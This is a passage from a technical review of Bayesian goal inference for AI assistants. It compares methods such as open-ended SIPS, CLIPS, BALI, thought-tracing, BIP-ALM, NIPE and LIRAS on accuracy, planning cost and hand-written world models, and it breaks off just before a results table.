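| Open-ended SIPS | 50 | 0.203 | 0.055 | 4.73 |
| Proposal alone | 50 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

These figures are for the more thorough of two planner settings. With the faster setting, exact inference averaged 0.153 and took 7.31 seconds per action, while open-ended SIPS averaged between 0.171 and 0.178 and took 0.08 to 0.95 seconds.

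Extra samples barely improve average accuracy, but they make the results much more consistent. With two samples, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the true word may get most of the probability in one run and none in the next. An assistant makes its estimate only once, so a good average over many runs doesn't help the user if that estimate is wrong. Twenty samples with the faster planner are a more realistic choice, with a standard deviation of 0.069 at 0.44 seconds per action.

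Oddly, sampling did slightly better than the exact calculation it approximates. This is probably because the proposal favours words that the stacks already resemble, which was often a good guess in these puzzles. The advantage would not carry over to a domain where the first steps reveal less about the goal.

In one puzzle the word was "chump", and the researchers chose the moves to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most participants did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last action. Open-ended SIPS with two samples mostly missed it too, while exact inference gave it a noticeable probability by the tenth action. Open-ended SIPS modeled human thinking well here because it missed what people missed, but an assistant with the same weakness would have started helping to spell the wrong word.

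A proposal can easily miss the true goal. Suppose each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the true goal. With two draws at each of 12 steps, the chance of drawing it at least once is 2.4%. With 50 draws per step, the chance rises to 45%. If the goal is never drawn, the effect is the same as giving it a prior of zero.

### Beyond the dictionary

The goal space in Block Words is large but closed, because a dictionary lists the possible words. The researchers used word frequencies to set the prior and to train the proposal, an n-gram model that learns which short sequences of letters are common.

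Even with these advantages, the proposal needed rules for choosing which stack of blocks to complete. The simplest rule picks any stack but favors those that look like parts of words. With this rule, 50 samples and the faster planner, the proposal alone gave the true word an average probability of 0.07, and inverse planning raised it to 0.16. The most sophisticated rule reached 0.176 with inverse planning. A planner can therefore make up for a vague proposal, as long as the proposal sometimes includes the true goal.

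In a kitchen, the counterpart of a partial word is a half-made dish. On the web, it might be a half-completed form or a set of open pages. There is no complete list of dinners or errands to train a proposal on, as a dictionary provides for words. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests using a large language model's statistics about which subgoals go together to build a small, fast model for each domain. It also suggests analysing the formal model of the environment to find which subgoals help with which goals, but this is possible only where such a model exists.

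The experiment also gives a reason for caution about statistics from text. Word frequencies in ordinary writing were a poor match for the words people expected in the game, and the fit improved when the researchers flattened the distribution. The dinners people write about may similarly differ from the ones they usually cook.

### Language models as proposers

A language model can write candidate goals in ordinary language, so nobody has to list them or invent a notation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about the preferences of someone walking between three restaurants. Three restaurants allow only six strict orders of preference, but the hypotheses also included looser possibilities, such as that the person chooses at random or wants whatever is most convenient.

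The looser hypotheses were useful. In one scenario, the person walked towards the Japanese restaurant, saw that it was open, then turned back and ate at the Chinese one. No strict order of preference explains that well. The researchers' system put 41.8% of the probability on three of the looser hypotheses, which a designer who listed only the six strict orders would have missed. GPT-4o, asked for the probabilities directly, put 12.6% on the same three. Both methods used the same 20 hypotheses, so the gap reflects how each method assigned probabilities, not how well GPT-4o proposed hypotheses.

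Even a list that perfectly captures what a person wants at the start can become outdated. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that people partly construct their preferences during a conversation. In their example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions that it should contain no dairy only when asked a question.

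GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue) is the dialogue system that Ghose and colleagues used for comparison. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), an earlier account of the system, states that no program can go through every goal expressible in language and proposes Bayesian inference over a smaller set of hypotheses. In one variant of the 2025 version, a language model compares candidate sets of goals in pairs, and the program keeps the sets that win often enough.

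Unlike a normalized posterior, these win rates can fall below the threshold for every candidate on a bad list, because two candidates that seem equally unlikely both take a loss. The system may then continue the conversation. This safeguard is only partial, because a wrong candidate can still win if the others are worse. Ma and colleagues say that exact inference is intractable in their setting, and they do not claim that GOOD is optimal or that its estimates converge.

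### When the proposer also checks the proposals

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) follows the structure of open-ended SIPS more closely, but without a planner. Its method, thought-tracing, begins with a written story. A language model divides the story into events, infers what a character perceived at each one, and writes four hypotheses about what the character was thinking.

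As the story continues, the language model extends each hypothesis and rates how likely the character's next action would be if that hypothesis were true. It chooses from six ratings, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", which become the hypotheses' weights. The program resamples when a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, and has the model paraphrase hypotheses when they become too similar. At the end, the model reads the story with a summary of the surviving hypotheses inserted after each event, and answers questions about the story.

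The researchers tested thought-tracing on four sets of questions. On one, which mainly tests whether a model can track true and false beliefs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%. They also used 200 questions from MMToM-QA, which describes people searching a home for an object and separates questions about beliefs from questions about goals.

| Language model | Belief questions, without / with thought-tracing | Goal questions, without / with thought-tracing |
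|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% / 78.4% | 39.8% / 37.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% / 59.8% | 42.9% / 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6% / 75.5% | 28.6% / 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0% / 60.8% | 32.7% / 29.6% |

Thought-tracing improved all four models' accuracy on beliefs but lowered it on goals. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, thought-tracing raised accuracy on goals from 28.6% to 46.9% for Gemini and from 32.7% to 40.8% for Qwen, but lowered it from 44.9% to 35.7% for Llama. We can't tell from the published scores whether it helped GPT-4o, because that model's average for step-by-step reasoning alone is lower than both of the scores being averaged.

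When Kim and colleagues examined the errors, they found that if a character came across the same object several times without touching it, the models tended to generate the hypothesis that the character was looking for it. The opposite is more likely, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. In open-ended SIPS, a planner would have given that hypothesis a low weight. In thought-tracing, the language model both generated the hypothesis and rated how well it explained the evidence.

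The ratings did help somewhat, since giving every hypothesis the same weight lowered average accuracy on MMToM-QA by between two and nine points in the three models tested. But thought-tracing does not divide by the probability of the proposal, because most commercial language models do not provide the probabilities this requires. As a result, nothing corrects for the repetition if a model suggests the same mistaken goal several times.

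This test was hard for language models because the researchers replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, which removed the everyday associations that help models guess what people want. They replaced the names because the original stories put things in strange places, such as a remote control in a fridge. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. The experiment shows that a familiar kind of reasoning can go wrong when no planner checks the proposals, but it doesn't show how often a current model would miss the goal in an ordinary kitchen.

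### Cooking with and without a list

Ghose and colleagues tested their system, BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), in a setting closer to an ordinary kitchen. A language model proposes goals based on what the person says and does, and adds or removes goals as the cooking continues. They ran 967 simulated trials in which the person made one of 30 recipes, including pasta, stews, salads and smoothies. In some trials the robot had the list of recipes, and in others it had to come up with the dish without it.

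On recipes averaging 22.7 steps, the robot made an average of 1.92 mistaken steps per meal with the list and 4.90 without it when it could not ask clarifying questions. Asking questions reduced the mistakes to 1.64 with the list and 4.10 without it, or 3.12 with a larger language model. When Ghose and colleagues also gave the robot many worked-out ways of making each recipe, mistakes fell to 0.12 without questions. That version relied on a classifier trained on 300,000 sequences of actions, which would be hard to collect for everything people cook.

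Without the list or any questions, the language model included the true recipe in its top three guesses 98.1% of the time. This figure may be too high, since it was only 88.9% with the list, and giving a robot all 30 recipes should not make it worse at naming the right one. The dishes were also familiar, the simulated cook never made a mistake or changed her mind, and the trials had no counterpart to "chump".

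A robot can't rely on questions to reveal a goal missing from its candidates. BALI asks the person a question when its uncertainty is high enough to justify the interruption. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many goals and low when one goal dominates. If the language model confidently proposes the wrong dish, entropy is low and the robot does not ask, even though a question would help most then.

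Even with an open list of goals, the robot is also limited to a fixed set of actions. BALI's PDDL description defines nine types, such as pouring, mixing and blending. The language model could suggest fresh bread as the goal, but the robot has no action for kneading.

Some newer work still avoids the problem of proposing goals. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the language model chooses from goals the researchers supply. In one example with lettered blocks, it narrows 21 possible arrangements to eight. Because the true goal is already on the list, such tests measure only how well a model judges candidates.

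### Proposing commands

Language models could also propose the commands behind a sentence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using constrained decoding for this. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from possibilities with different probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program rules out any continuation that would break the grammar of the notation, so the result is always a well-formed command. After "(handover you me", for example, the next item has to be something one person can hand to another.

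For "Can you get the red key?", the model might propose two commands, one to pick up the key and one to hand it over. CLIPS would then compute how likely each plan is to produce these commands, and how likely each command is to produce the sentence. Dividing by the probability of each proposal, as open-ended SIPS does for goals, would correct for the model proposing some commands more often than others. The computation would depend on the number of proposals instead of the thousands of commands that a long plan allows.

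A grammar guarantees that a command is well formed, but not that it matches what the speaker meant. In the CLIPS household, constrained decoding would have to turn even the remark about a cold evening into a command to grab something.

Missing commands can also eliminate goals that are on the list. If the model proposes five commands for a sentence, and the plan for the true goal would not have produced any of them, the estimated probability of the sentence under that plan is zero. Since CLIPS multiplies the weights at every step, the true goal stays at zero for the rest of the episode. Giving every plan a small minimum probability of producing any sentence would prevent this, because a missed command would count against a goal without ruling it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left the whole approach for future work, so its accuracy with real instructions is unknown.

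## The cost of planning for every hypothesis

An action is evidence for a goal only in comparison with what else the person could have done. To score a single step, a program must therefore compare the best route to the goal after that step with the best route after each step the person could have taken instead. It must do this for every candidate goal, and again each time the person moves.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* takes the most direct approach, searching for the best complete plan for every situation and action it meets during inference. It uses A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route, which first explores the states that look most promising according to a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance still to go. With four goals, five available actions and ten observed steps, NIPE runs 200 searches.

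### How the cost grows

In the O(GBT) formula from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the planning budget B is a limit the designer sets, such as the number of states a search may examine. Doubling B only doubles the computation. But the formula doesn't account for how large B must be to give good estimates, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

If 30 items can each be in a cupboard or on the table, there are 2^30 arrangements, or about 1.07 billion, and every extra item doubles the number. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With four actions available at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten actions and about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20. A good heuristic lets the planner skip nearly all of them, but someone has to find one for the domain.

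No general way around this is known. Even in the basic form of planning, with a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the length of its description.

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) apply the same kind of analysis to inverse planning in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*. They ask how people infer goals so quickly when the general problem is NP-hard, which again means that no known method is fast in every case. They look for an answer in fixed-parameter tractability, the idea that a problem that is hard in general may be easy when a particular quantity, such as the number of goals, stays small. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) reason similarly that everyday conversation may be so fast because features of the situation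 make the computation tractable.

These results concern the worst cases, and most kitchens are probably much easier. But they give a reason not to extrapolate from small domains. In a maze with four gems and a handful of keys, all the relevant quantities are small, so fast inference there is little evidence of how long inference would take when several of them grow together.

### What CLIPS had to search

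CLIPS plans for both a human and a robot, which makes each search harder. If each has six possible actions, there are 36 combinations at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the two take turns, so the planner considers only six options at a time and can still find the best plan.

In the maze, each of the 16 combinations of gem and action costs needs its own joint policy. In all four sets of costs, picking up a key costs the human 5 and the robot 1. The sets differ in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 1 or 5, and in whether the human's other actions, such as walking, cost 1 or 2. Using several sets allows for people who prefer to leave more or less of the work to the robot. With only one set, a request for a key that the human could easily have fetched herself might look irrational under every goal. The 33 values of β require no extra planning, because β affects only how the program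 converts costs into probabilities.

At each observed step, CLIPS runs an A* search for each of the 16 policies from every state that is one action away. Each search can examine up to 2^18 (262,144) states. With five neighbouring states, the upper limit is about 21 million states per observed step.

Several techniques keep the actual number lower. The heuristic identifies the keys and doors between the current state and the gem, and estimates the cost of connecting them all. The planner ignores irrelevant actions, such as picking up a key that opens no door on the way. It also stops searching as soon as it reaches a previously found path to the goal.

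Even an unfinished search improves later ones. Suppose a search runs out of budget at a state 12 steps from its start, where the heuristic estimates another 8 steps to the goal. The whole route should then take about 20 steps, so a state 5 steps along it gets a new estimate of 15. The next search uses these updated estimates as its heuristic.

These techniques made the search fast enough for the maze, but the same kind of search did not work in the simulated household. A large search budget caused unpredictable delays, and a small one made the cost estimates unstable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore replaced the search there with a hand-derived formula. It counts the items still to collect and the movements still to make, which gives a lower bound on the true cost.

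A lower bound works because the Boltzmann policy depends only on differences between costs. If the formula underestimates the cost of every action by 10, the probabilities stay the same. Unstable estimates are much more harmful. Suppose two actions are equally good and β is 1. If a search that ended too early raises the estimated cost of one action by 2, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the person takes such an overestimated action three times and the same error recurs under her true goal, the likelihood of that goal falls by a factor of about 74 relative to a rival goal that the planner evaluated correctly.

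CLIPS also has to plan when it chooses how to help. At that stage it drops every hypothesis with a weight below 0.02, and in the maze it limits each policy update to 2^16 states and ten seconds.

CLIPS thus needed a different planning method for each of its two domains, and both methods depended on its designers' knowledge of the tasks. The designers hope to replace the household formula with general-purpose lower bounds, which planners can compute from any PDDL description. If such bounds work well, nobody would have to write that formula by hand, although someone would still have to write the description.

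### Planning only as far as the person does

SIPS reduces the computation by assuming that people plan only a little way ahead. In this 2020 model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the number of states that a person examines in each search varies at random, averaging 38 with the settings in the main experiments. A single CLIPS search may examine up to 262,144.

The program keeps ten hypotheses for each goal, each pairing the goal with a partial plan. When it observes a new action, it only has to compare the action with the prediction of each plan that already covers the current step and situation. It searches again only for hypotheses whose plans have run out or do not cover the new situation, so most observations require few new searches.

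"Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents" compares SIPS with a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that tries to calculate the value of every state for every goal before it interprets any behaviour. Most of the test domains have too many states for this, so the method was run with up to 250,000 updates to randomly chosen states. An "oracle" version was given in advance the states the agent would visit. No real assistant could have this information, but the oracle version is a useful benchmark.

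The domains were a taxi collecting a passenger, a maze of keys and gems, Block Words with five possible words, and a cybersecurity task where an intruder attacks up to ten servers. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems where the method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions.

| Domain | Goals | States | Seconds per step: SIPS / baseline / oracle | Accuracy: SIPS / baseline / oracle |
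|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.55 / 0.16 / 0.12 | 67% / 92% / 86% |
| Maze | 3 | about 10^5 | 0.86 / 154 / 7.01 | 74% / 33% / 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10^5 | 4.15 / 63.6 / 2.12 | 91% / 56% / 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | about 10^30 | 28.0 / 1,069 / 6.00 | 87% / 5% / 100% |

By average time per step, SIPS was about 180 times faster than the baseline in the maze, 38 times faster in intrusion detection and 15 times faster in Block Words. In the taxi domain, which is small enough to calculate in full, SIPS was 16 times slower. *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives the speed-up as 20 to 150 times, while Zhi-Xuan's *2024 faculty research statement* gives 100 to 1,000. The results include a ratio of about 1,000, but it is for start-up time in the maze, where SIPS took 3.3 seconds and the baseline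 3,326. After start-up, the baseline was faster, taking 0.12 seconds per step compared with 0.70 for SIPS.

The baseline is also weak. Its calculations had not converged, so it was no more accurate than guessing, at 33% with three goals and 5% with 20. The oracle version was faster than SIPS in three of the four domains and usually more accurate, which suggests that much of the computing time goes into finding out which states matter. The researchers did not time SIPS against older goal-recognition methods that use fast general-purpose planners. They objected that those methods assume the goal is always still achievable, and so can't recognise the goal behind a failed plan.

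Still, SIPS reached 87% accuracy in a domain with about 10^30 states after visiting an average of 13,321 of them. Its start-up time of more than six minutes was slow for an assistant, but a method that had to visit every state could never have finished.

### Whether a short search is good enough

In CLIPS, the likelihood depends on the true cost of reaching the goal, so stopping the search early introduces errors, as it did in the household. In SIPS, the short search is part of the hypothesis about the person. If she examined about 38 states before acting, stopping the program's search at about 38 states introduces no error. Errors arise when she planned further ahead, or less far, than the program assumes.

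The researchers tested this by running SIPS on other kinds of agents. When the agents matched its assumptions, its accuracy after observing three-quarters of the actions was 73% in the maze and 87% in Block Words. For agents that planned optimally, it was 80% in both. For agents that examined only about eight states on average, it fell to 53% and 70%, partly because their erratic behaviour reveals less about the goal. For five human volunteers, it was 79% in the maze and 73% in Block Words.

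Underestimating how far people plan therefore did little harm in these two domains. The heuristic mattered more in Block Words, where accuracy fell to 43% when the agents judged their progress only by counting the unmet parts of the goal.

When a limited search budget is only an approximation, reducing it can lower accuracy, as it did for exact inference in the later Block Words experiment. Short searches are even riskier when an early action makes sense only because of something much later. Someone who buys yeast on Friday may be planning to bake bread on Sunday. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead won't reach the baking, so it can connect the yeast to the bread only if its heuristic already counts yeast as progress towards bread. In a maze, distance to the gem is a reasonable heuristic and takes almost no work to compute, but everyday errands have no equally simple measure of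 progress.

### Scoring actions with a language model

Another way to reduce the computation is to replace the search with a learned policy, a model trained to predict what someone with a given goal would do next. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the policy as the computational bottleneck in inverse planning and uses a language model to supply it, in a system called BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models).

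BIP-ALM first converts video and text into a list of facts, such as which items are in the fridge. It gives the language model these facts, a hypothetical goal and the places where the person might think the object is. The model outputs the probability of the action the person took. BIP-ALM multiplies these probabilities across the steps, much as CLIPS does, and compares the products for different hypotheses.

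In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. If she wanted the plate, she would have picked it up. Under BIP-ALM, her actions are 1.32 times as probable if she is looking for salmon as if she is looking for the plate. This ratio correctly favors salmon, but only weakly.

Jin and colleagues trained the language models for BIP-ALM on 1,000 simulated videos with known goals and beliefs. Both models were small, with six or seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test had 600 two-choice questions about people searching simulated apartments, so guessing would score 50%.

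Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept this design but used Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Instead of training the large model for the task, they trained a small one and used the change in its predictions to adjust those of the large one:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

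Suppose there are two possible actions, closing the oven and taking the plate, and the hypothesis is that Karen wants salmon. The large model gives closing the oven a probability of 0.3. Training has raised the small model's probability for it from 0.5 to 0.8. The adjusted values are 0.3 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.48 for closing the oven and 0.7 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.28 for taking the plate. Dividing by their sum gives closing the oven a probability of 0.63.

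Both groups compared their systems with language models that answered the same questions directly:

| System | Input | Belief questions | Goal questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | video and text | 55.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% |
| BIP-ALM, 7 billion parameters | video and text | 80.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 405 billion | video and text | 87.1% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Humans | video and text | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
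| GPT-4 | text | 62.0% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini | text | 64.3% | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | text | 71.5% | 51.4% | 61.5% |
| BIP-ALM, 7 billion parameters | text | 82.3% | 58.7% | 70.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 405 billion | text | 82.7% | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| Humans | text | 91.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% |

The human figures come from a sample of 120 questions. Although o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, reason at length before they answer, they scored far below the Bayesian systems on goals.

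On questions about goals, GPT-4V did worse than guessing because it kept making the same mistake. When someone opened a container and closed it again, it tended to conclude that they wanted something inside. GPT-4V answered 4% of these questions correctly, while BIP-ALM with the seven-billion-parameter model answered 72% correctly.

The comparison is uneven because the Bayesian systems were trained on data from the same simulator as the test, and the general-purpose models were not. Jin and colleagues partly addressed this by training a 13-billion-parameter video model on the same data, which raised its score only from 40.2% to 47.5%. This suggests the structure of the inference helps, but a stronger model might have learned more from the data. All the language models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how current ones would perform.

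### What a learned policy gives up

A planner can find the best route through a maze it has never seen because it calculates the route from the map, whereas a language model must have learned enough to guess what a sensible person would do. In these tests, much of that knowledge came from training on simulator data. Without that training, the seven-billion-parameter version of BIP-ALM scored 53.3% on questions about goals when it had both video and text, barely better than guessing.

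Larger models still needed this training. An untrained Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 69.4% overall as the policy, while a trained version with eight billion scored 75.7%. On questions about containers that people opened and closed, the large model answered 21.3% correctly before the adjustment and 76.5% after it. The mistake resembles the one Kim and colleagues found in thought-tracing, where models concluded that a character wanted an object she kept ignoring.

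The training did transfer to some new conditions. On a separate test in which three people controlled the figures in two unfamiliar apartments, BIP-ALM scored 77.0%. Zhang and colleagues moved the questions to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, where their largest system scored between 79.7% and 80.5%. These settings may not have been very challenging, because an untrained model with 70 billion parameters did slightly better in them than in the original apartments. Following a search for an object in a new setting also does not show that a system has learned how people do other kinds of tasks, such as filing tax returns.

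Both groups acknowledge that the policy is a guess. Jin and colleagues report that action probabilities were sometimes wrong because the language models failed at planning, and Zhang and colleagues include an error term in their formula for the policy. These errors can compound because the posterior multiplies the policy's probabilities over every step. Suppose the model consistently underestimates each action's probability under the true goal by 10%. After 36 actions, the average number in the test videos, the true goal's likelihood would be about 44 times too low. A systematic misunderstanding of how people pursue a goal could accumulate this way, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

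Long plans can also require a larger model. In a separate planning test in VirtualHome, Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of models with eight and 70 billion parameters declined as the number of steps increased, and only the model with 405 billion maintained it. The computation required then depends on the size of the model instead of the size of the search. It may fall as models improve, since a newer Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 82.0% on the main test with the same adjustment, slightly more than the 405-billion-parameter version.

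A learned policy removes only the planning budget from the formula for the total computation. The program still has to run the language model for every hypothesis at every step, and the questions in these tests never involved more than two hypotheses. *MindZero* avoids scoring each action under each goal, but this makes its estimates harder to check.

### Planning when to ask

An assistant must also decide how to act on its estimate of the goal. In principle, this is a game between the human and the assistant in which only the human knows the goal. Solving such games exactly is intractable in general, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a fixed model of how the human behaves. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with hidden information, which here is the goal.

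CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest average cost, an approximation called Q_MDP. Each cost in the average comes from a plan for a known goal, so the calculation treats the goal as uncertain now but known from the next step on, whatever the robot does. It therefore assigns no value to the information the robot would gain by asking a question.

Suppose a robot stands halfway between two keys, each four steps away in opposite directions. The human needs one of them, and both are equally probable. A step costs 1, waiting costs 0.6 as in CLIPS, and asking a question would cost 1. Q_MDP evaluates the options as follows:

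- A step towards one key leads to a total cost of 4 if it is the right key and 6 if it is the wrong one, for an average of 5.
- Asking costs 1, plus 4 to fetch the right key, for a total of 5.
- Waiting costs 0.6, plus 4 to fetch the right key, for a total of 4.6.

The robot waits, and if the human does nothing to reveal her goal, the calculation gives the same result at the next step and the robot waits again. The true cost of asking would have been 5. Choosing a key at random and learning only on arrival whether it was right would have cost 4 or 12, for an average of 8. Waiting is sensible if the human is about to move and show which key she needs, but Q_MDP selects it even if she is standing still and waiting for the robot. CLIPS couldn't have asked anyway, because its actions don't include questions.

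Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose belief-space planning as a remedy. The planner would predict how each action might change both the maze and the robot's estimate of the goal. It could then calculate that getting an answer would avoid a walk long enough to justify the interruption.

This adds more computation because the robot has to simulate the human's possible responses to predict what it would learn, updating its probabilities after each one. Every update involves planning for every hypothesis. If the robot has five options at each turn and the human has five possible responses, looking four turns ahead means considering 25^4, or 390,625, sequences. CLIPS would have to update 16 joint policies along each sequence, although a good search method could skip many of them.

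BALI, the cooking robot, avoids most of this computation by simply asking whenever its uncertainty is high, but this can lead to unnecessary questions. In the CLIPS puzzle with two red doors, for example, the robot can help without knowing which gem the human wants. To recognise that the answer wouldn't change its next action, the robot has to compare what it would do after each possible reply. Looking one question ahead like this would take far less computation than full belief-space planning, and would be enough for the robot between the two keys.

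## World models written by hand

A planner can only search a world that someone has described to it. In the maze, CLIPS started with an exact description of every wall, key and door, and of the rules for walking and unlocking. Even if planning took no time, someone would still have to write such a description for each new setting, and mistakes in it would carry over into the inferred goals.

### What a planner needs

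A PDDL description has a general part, which applies to every maze of the same kind, and a particular part, which describes one maze. The general part defines the actions, the types of object (such as keys, doors and agents), and the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of those objects, such as "this door is locked". The particular part lists the maze's objects, their locations, and the predicates that are true at the start.

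Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. This is an action for unlocking a door, simplified from an example in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door ?a - agent)
  :precondition (and (locked ?d) (next-to ?a ?d)
                     (holding ?a ?k) (same-colour ?k ?d))
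  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (holding ?a ?k))))
```

The words with question marks stand for any agent, key and door. The agent must have the key and be next to the door, the door must be locked, and the key and door must share a colour. Afterwards the door is unlocked and the agent no longer has the key. Deleting "(not (holding ?a ?k))" from the last line would change the game so that one key opens every door of its colour.

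The planner also needs a cost for each action, because inverse planning infers people's goals from how efficiently their actions would achieve them. If the costs are wrong, a sensible detour can look inefficient.

Finally, something has to turn the scene into symbols. A camera in a kitchen produces pictures, but the planner needs statements such as "the plate is on the table", updated after every action. CLIPS received these statements ready-made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that deriving them from a picture of a maze takes complex spatial reasoning, and GPT-4V had trouble with it.

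### What the designers of CLIPS wrote

An assistant that interprets language needs more than an ordinary planner, because its designers also have to specify what people are likely to talk about. Besides the PDDL descriptions and the planning shortcuts, the designers of CLIPS supplied the following for each domain:

| Part | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 4 gems | 6 meals, 12 table settings or 12 sets of drinks, depending on the scenario |
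| Action costs | 4 alternative sets | 1 set, in which every action costs 1 |
| Actions worth mentioning | Picking up a key, handing it over, unlocking a door | Grabbing an item |
| Details worth mentioning | Colour | Type of item |
| Longest command | 3 actions | 4 actions |
| Commands discarded | Those with more than two types of action, with only the speaker acting, or with dependent steps | Those with any action by the speaker |
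| Example translations | 18 | 12 |

Some of the work was more specific than the table suggests. In the household, the most efficient joint plan splits the fetching between the human and the helper, but people often ask a helper to bring everything that is left. The designers therefore had the program simulate the plan behind each sentence as if the human would collect nothing more herself. That assumption suits requests for forks but would make little sense in the maze.

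The household model is also much simpler than a real household. A stew in CLIPS consists of an onion, a carrot, a main ingredient and wine, all placed on the table. The stew is never cooked, so the model doesn't have to represent heat, water or time.

Programs could learn some of these parts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating how worth mentioning each action is, using either a collection of texts or how distinctive the action is of a particular goal. They also suggest learning the likely action costs in advance. Both methods would need data from the new domain, and neither would supply the actions or their preconditions.

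None of this takes much work for one domain. For a robot that did the same job in the same warehouse for ten years, writing the model would be a small part of the cost. But a general assistant has to handle new domains all the time, and faster planning doesn't reduce the work of describing them.

### A booking page and a kitchen

In the earlier example, a woman looks at Friday in her calendar, opens a restaurant's website and asks an assistant to sort out the evening. The buttons and text boxes on the booking page are easy to list because they are in the page's code, but it is harder to establish what they do. The "Confirm" button may work only after she has chosen a date, a time and a party size. It may also charge a deposit that varies by day. Another customer may take the last table while she is typing. Much of this depends on the restaurant's server, not on anything visible on the page.

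The model also needs to include how much she minds each action. Typing a phone number takes ten seconds, but she may dislike giving it out so much that she would rather go elsewhere. If the model counts only seconds, her switch to another restaurant's site looks like a change of goal. The model also covers only one site. The next restaurant's site will have different buttons, and either site may change next month.

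A real kitchen has fewer hidden rules but is harder to divide into symbols. Onions soften gradually, so anyone writing a PDDL model with a predicate for "soft" has to decide when it becomes true. Pouring milk requires an open carton, but it also requires that the carton isn't empty, the milk isn't frozen, and the glass is upright. People rarely state these extra conditions because everybody knows them, and it is hard to be sure a list of them is complete.

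### From descriptions to code

Language models are trained on many descriptions of kitchens and websites, and they can write code, so an obvious remedy is to have one write the PDDL.

NIPE, the earliest of these systems, does part of this. It starts with a short story about Alice, who is on an obstacle course with gold, silver and bronze trophies behind locked doors. Given two or three worked examples from similar stories, GPT-3.5 translates the sentences into code for the layout, the rules and Alice's actions. The program draws a map that fits the layout and then performs ordinary inverse planning. If the code breaks the format or will not run, the program discards it and has GPT-3.5 write another version.

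The researchers tested NIPE on 18 stories and recruited 46 people to rate how likely Alice was to want each trophy. NIPE's estimates correlated with the average ratings at 0.93. When asked for ratings directly, GPT-4 reached 0.66 and GPT-3.5 only 0.10, although NIPE used GPT-3.5 for its translating.

The difference was clearest when keys opened only doors of a *different* colour. In one story the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a yellow key. GPT-4 rated gold and silver at 6 out of 7 and bronze at 1, even though its instructions stated that yellow keys can't unlock yellow doors. NIPE and the human raters favoured bronze. Once the rule is in the code, the planner always applies it, however strongly ordinary text associates yellow keys with yellow doors.

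But the language model wrote only a small part of the world. In the published example, it could change only the unlock action in the general part of the PDDL. The researchers wrote the other actions, the program that draws the maps, and a prior that favours nearby trophies. NIPE shows that a language model can adapt an existing model to a new rule, which is much easier than describing a new domain.

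Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, leave much more to the language model. Their system, LIRAS, takes written instructions and a series of pictures, and works in four steps:

1. A language model that accepts images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes the general part of the PDDL from the instructions.
2. It writes a description of the person, with her possible goals, the possible costs of her actions, and whether she can see the whole scene.
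3. It examines each picture one grid square at a time and writes PDDL for whatever is there. A program then works out which actions connect one picture to the next.
4. An extended version of SIPS infers the person's goals, beliefs, preferences or costs, depending on the question.

Every domain used the same set of prompts. The tests included two established psychology experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck but can't see all the trucks. In the other, an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain and may collect packages. The rest were mazes of keys and gems under different rules. The table gives each system's correlation with average human judgments. "Without inference" means that Gemini wrote the same symbolic model but answered the question itself.

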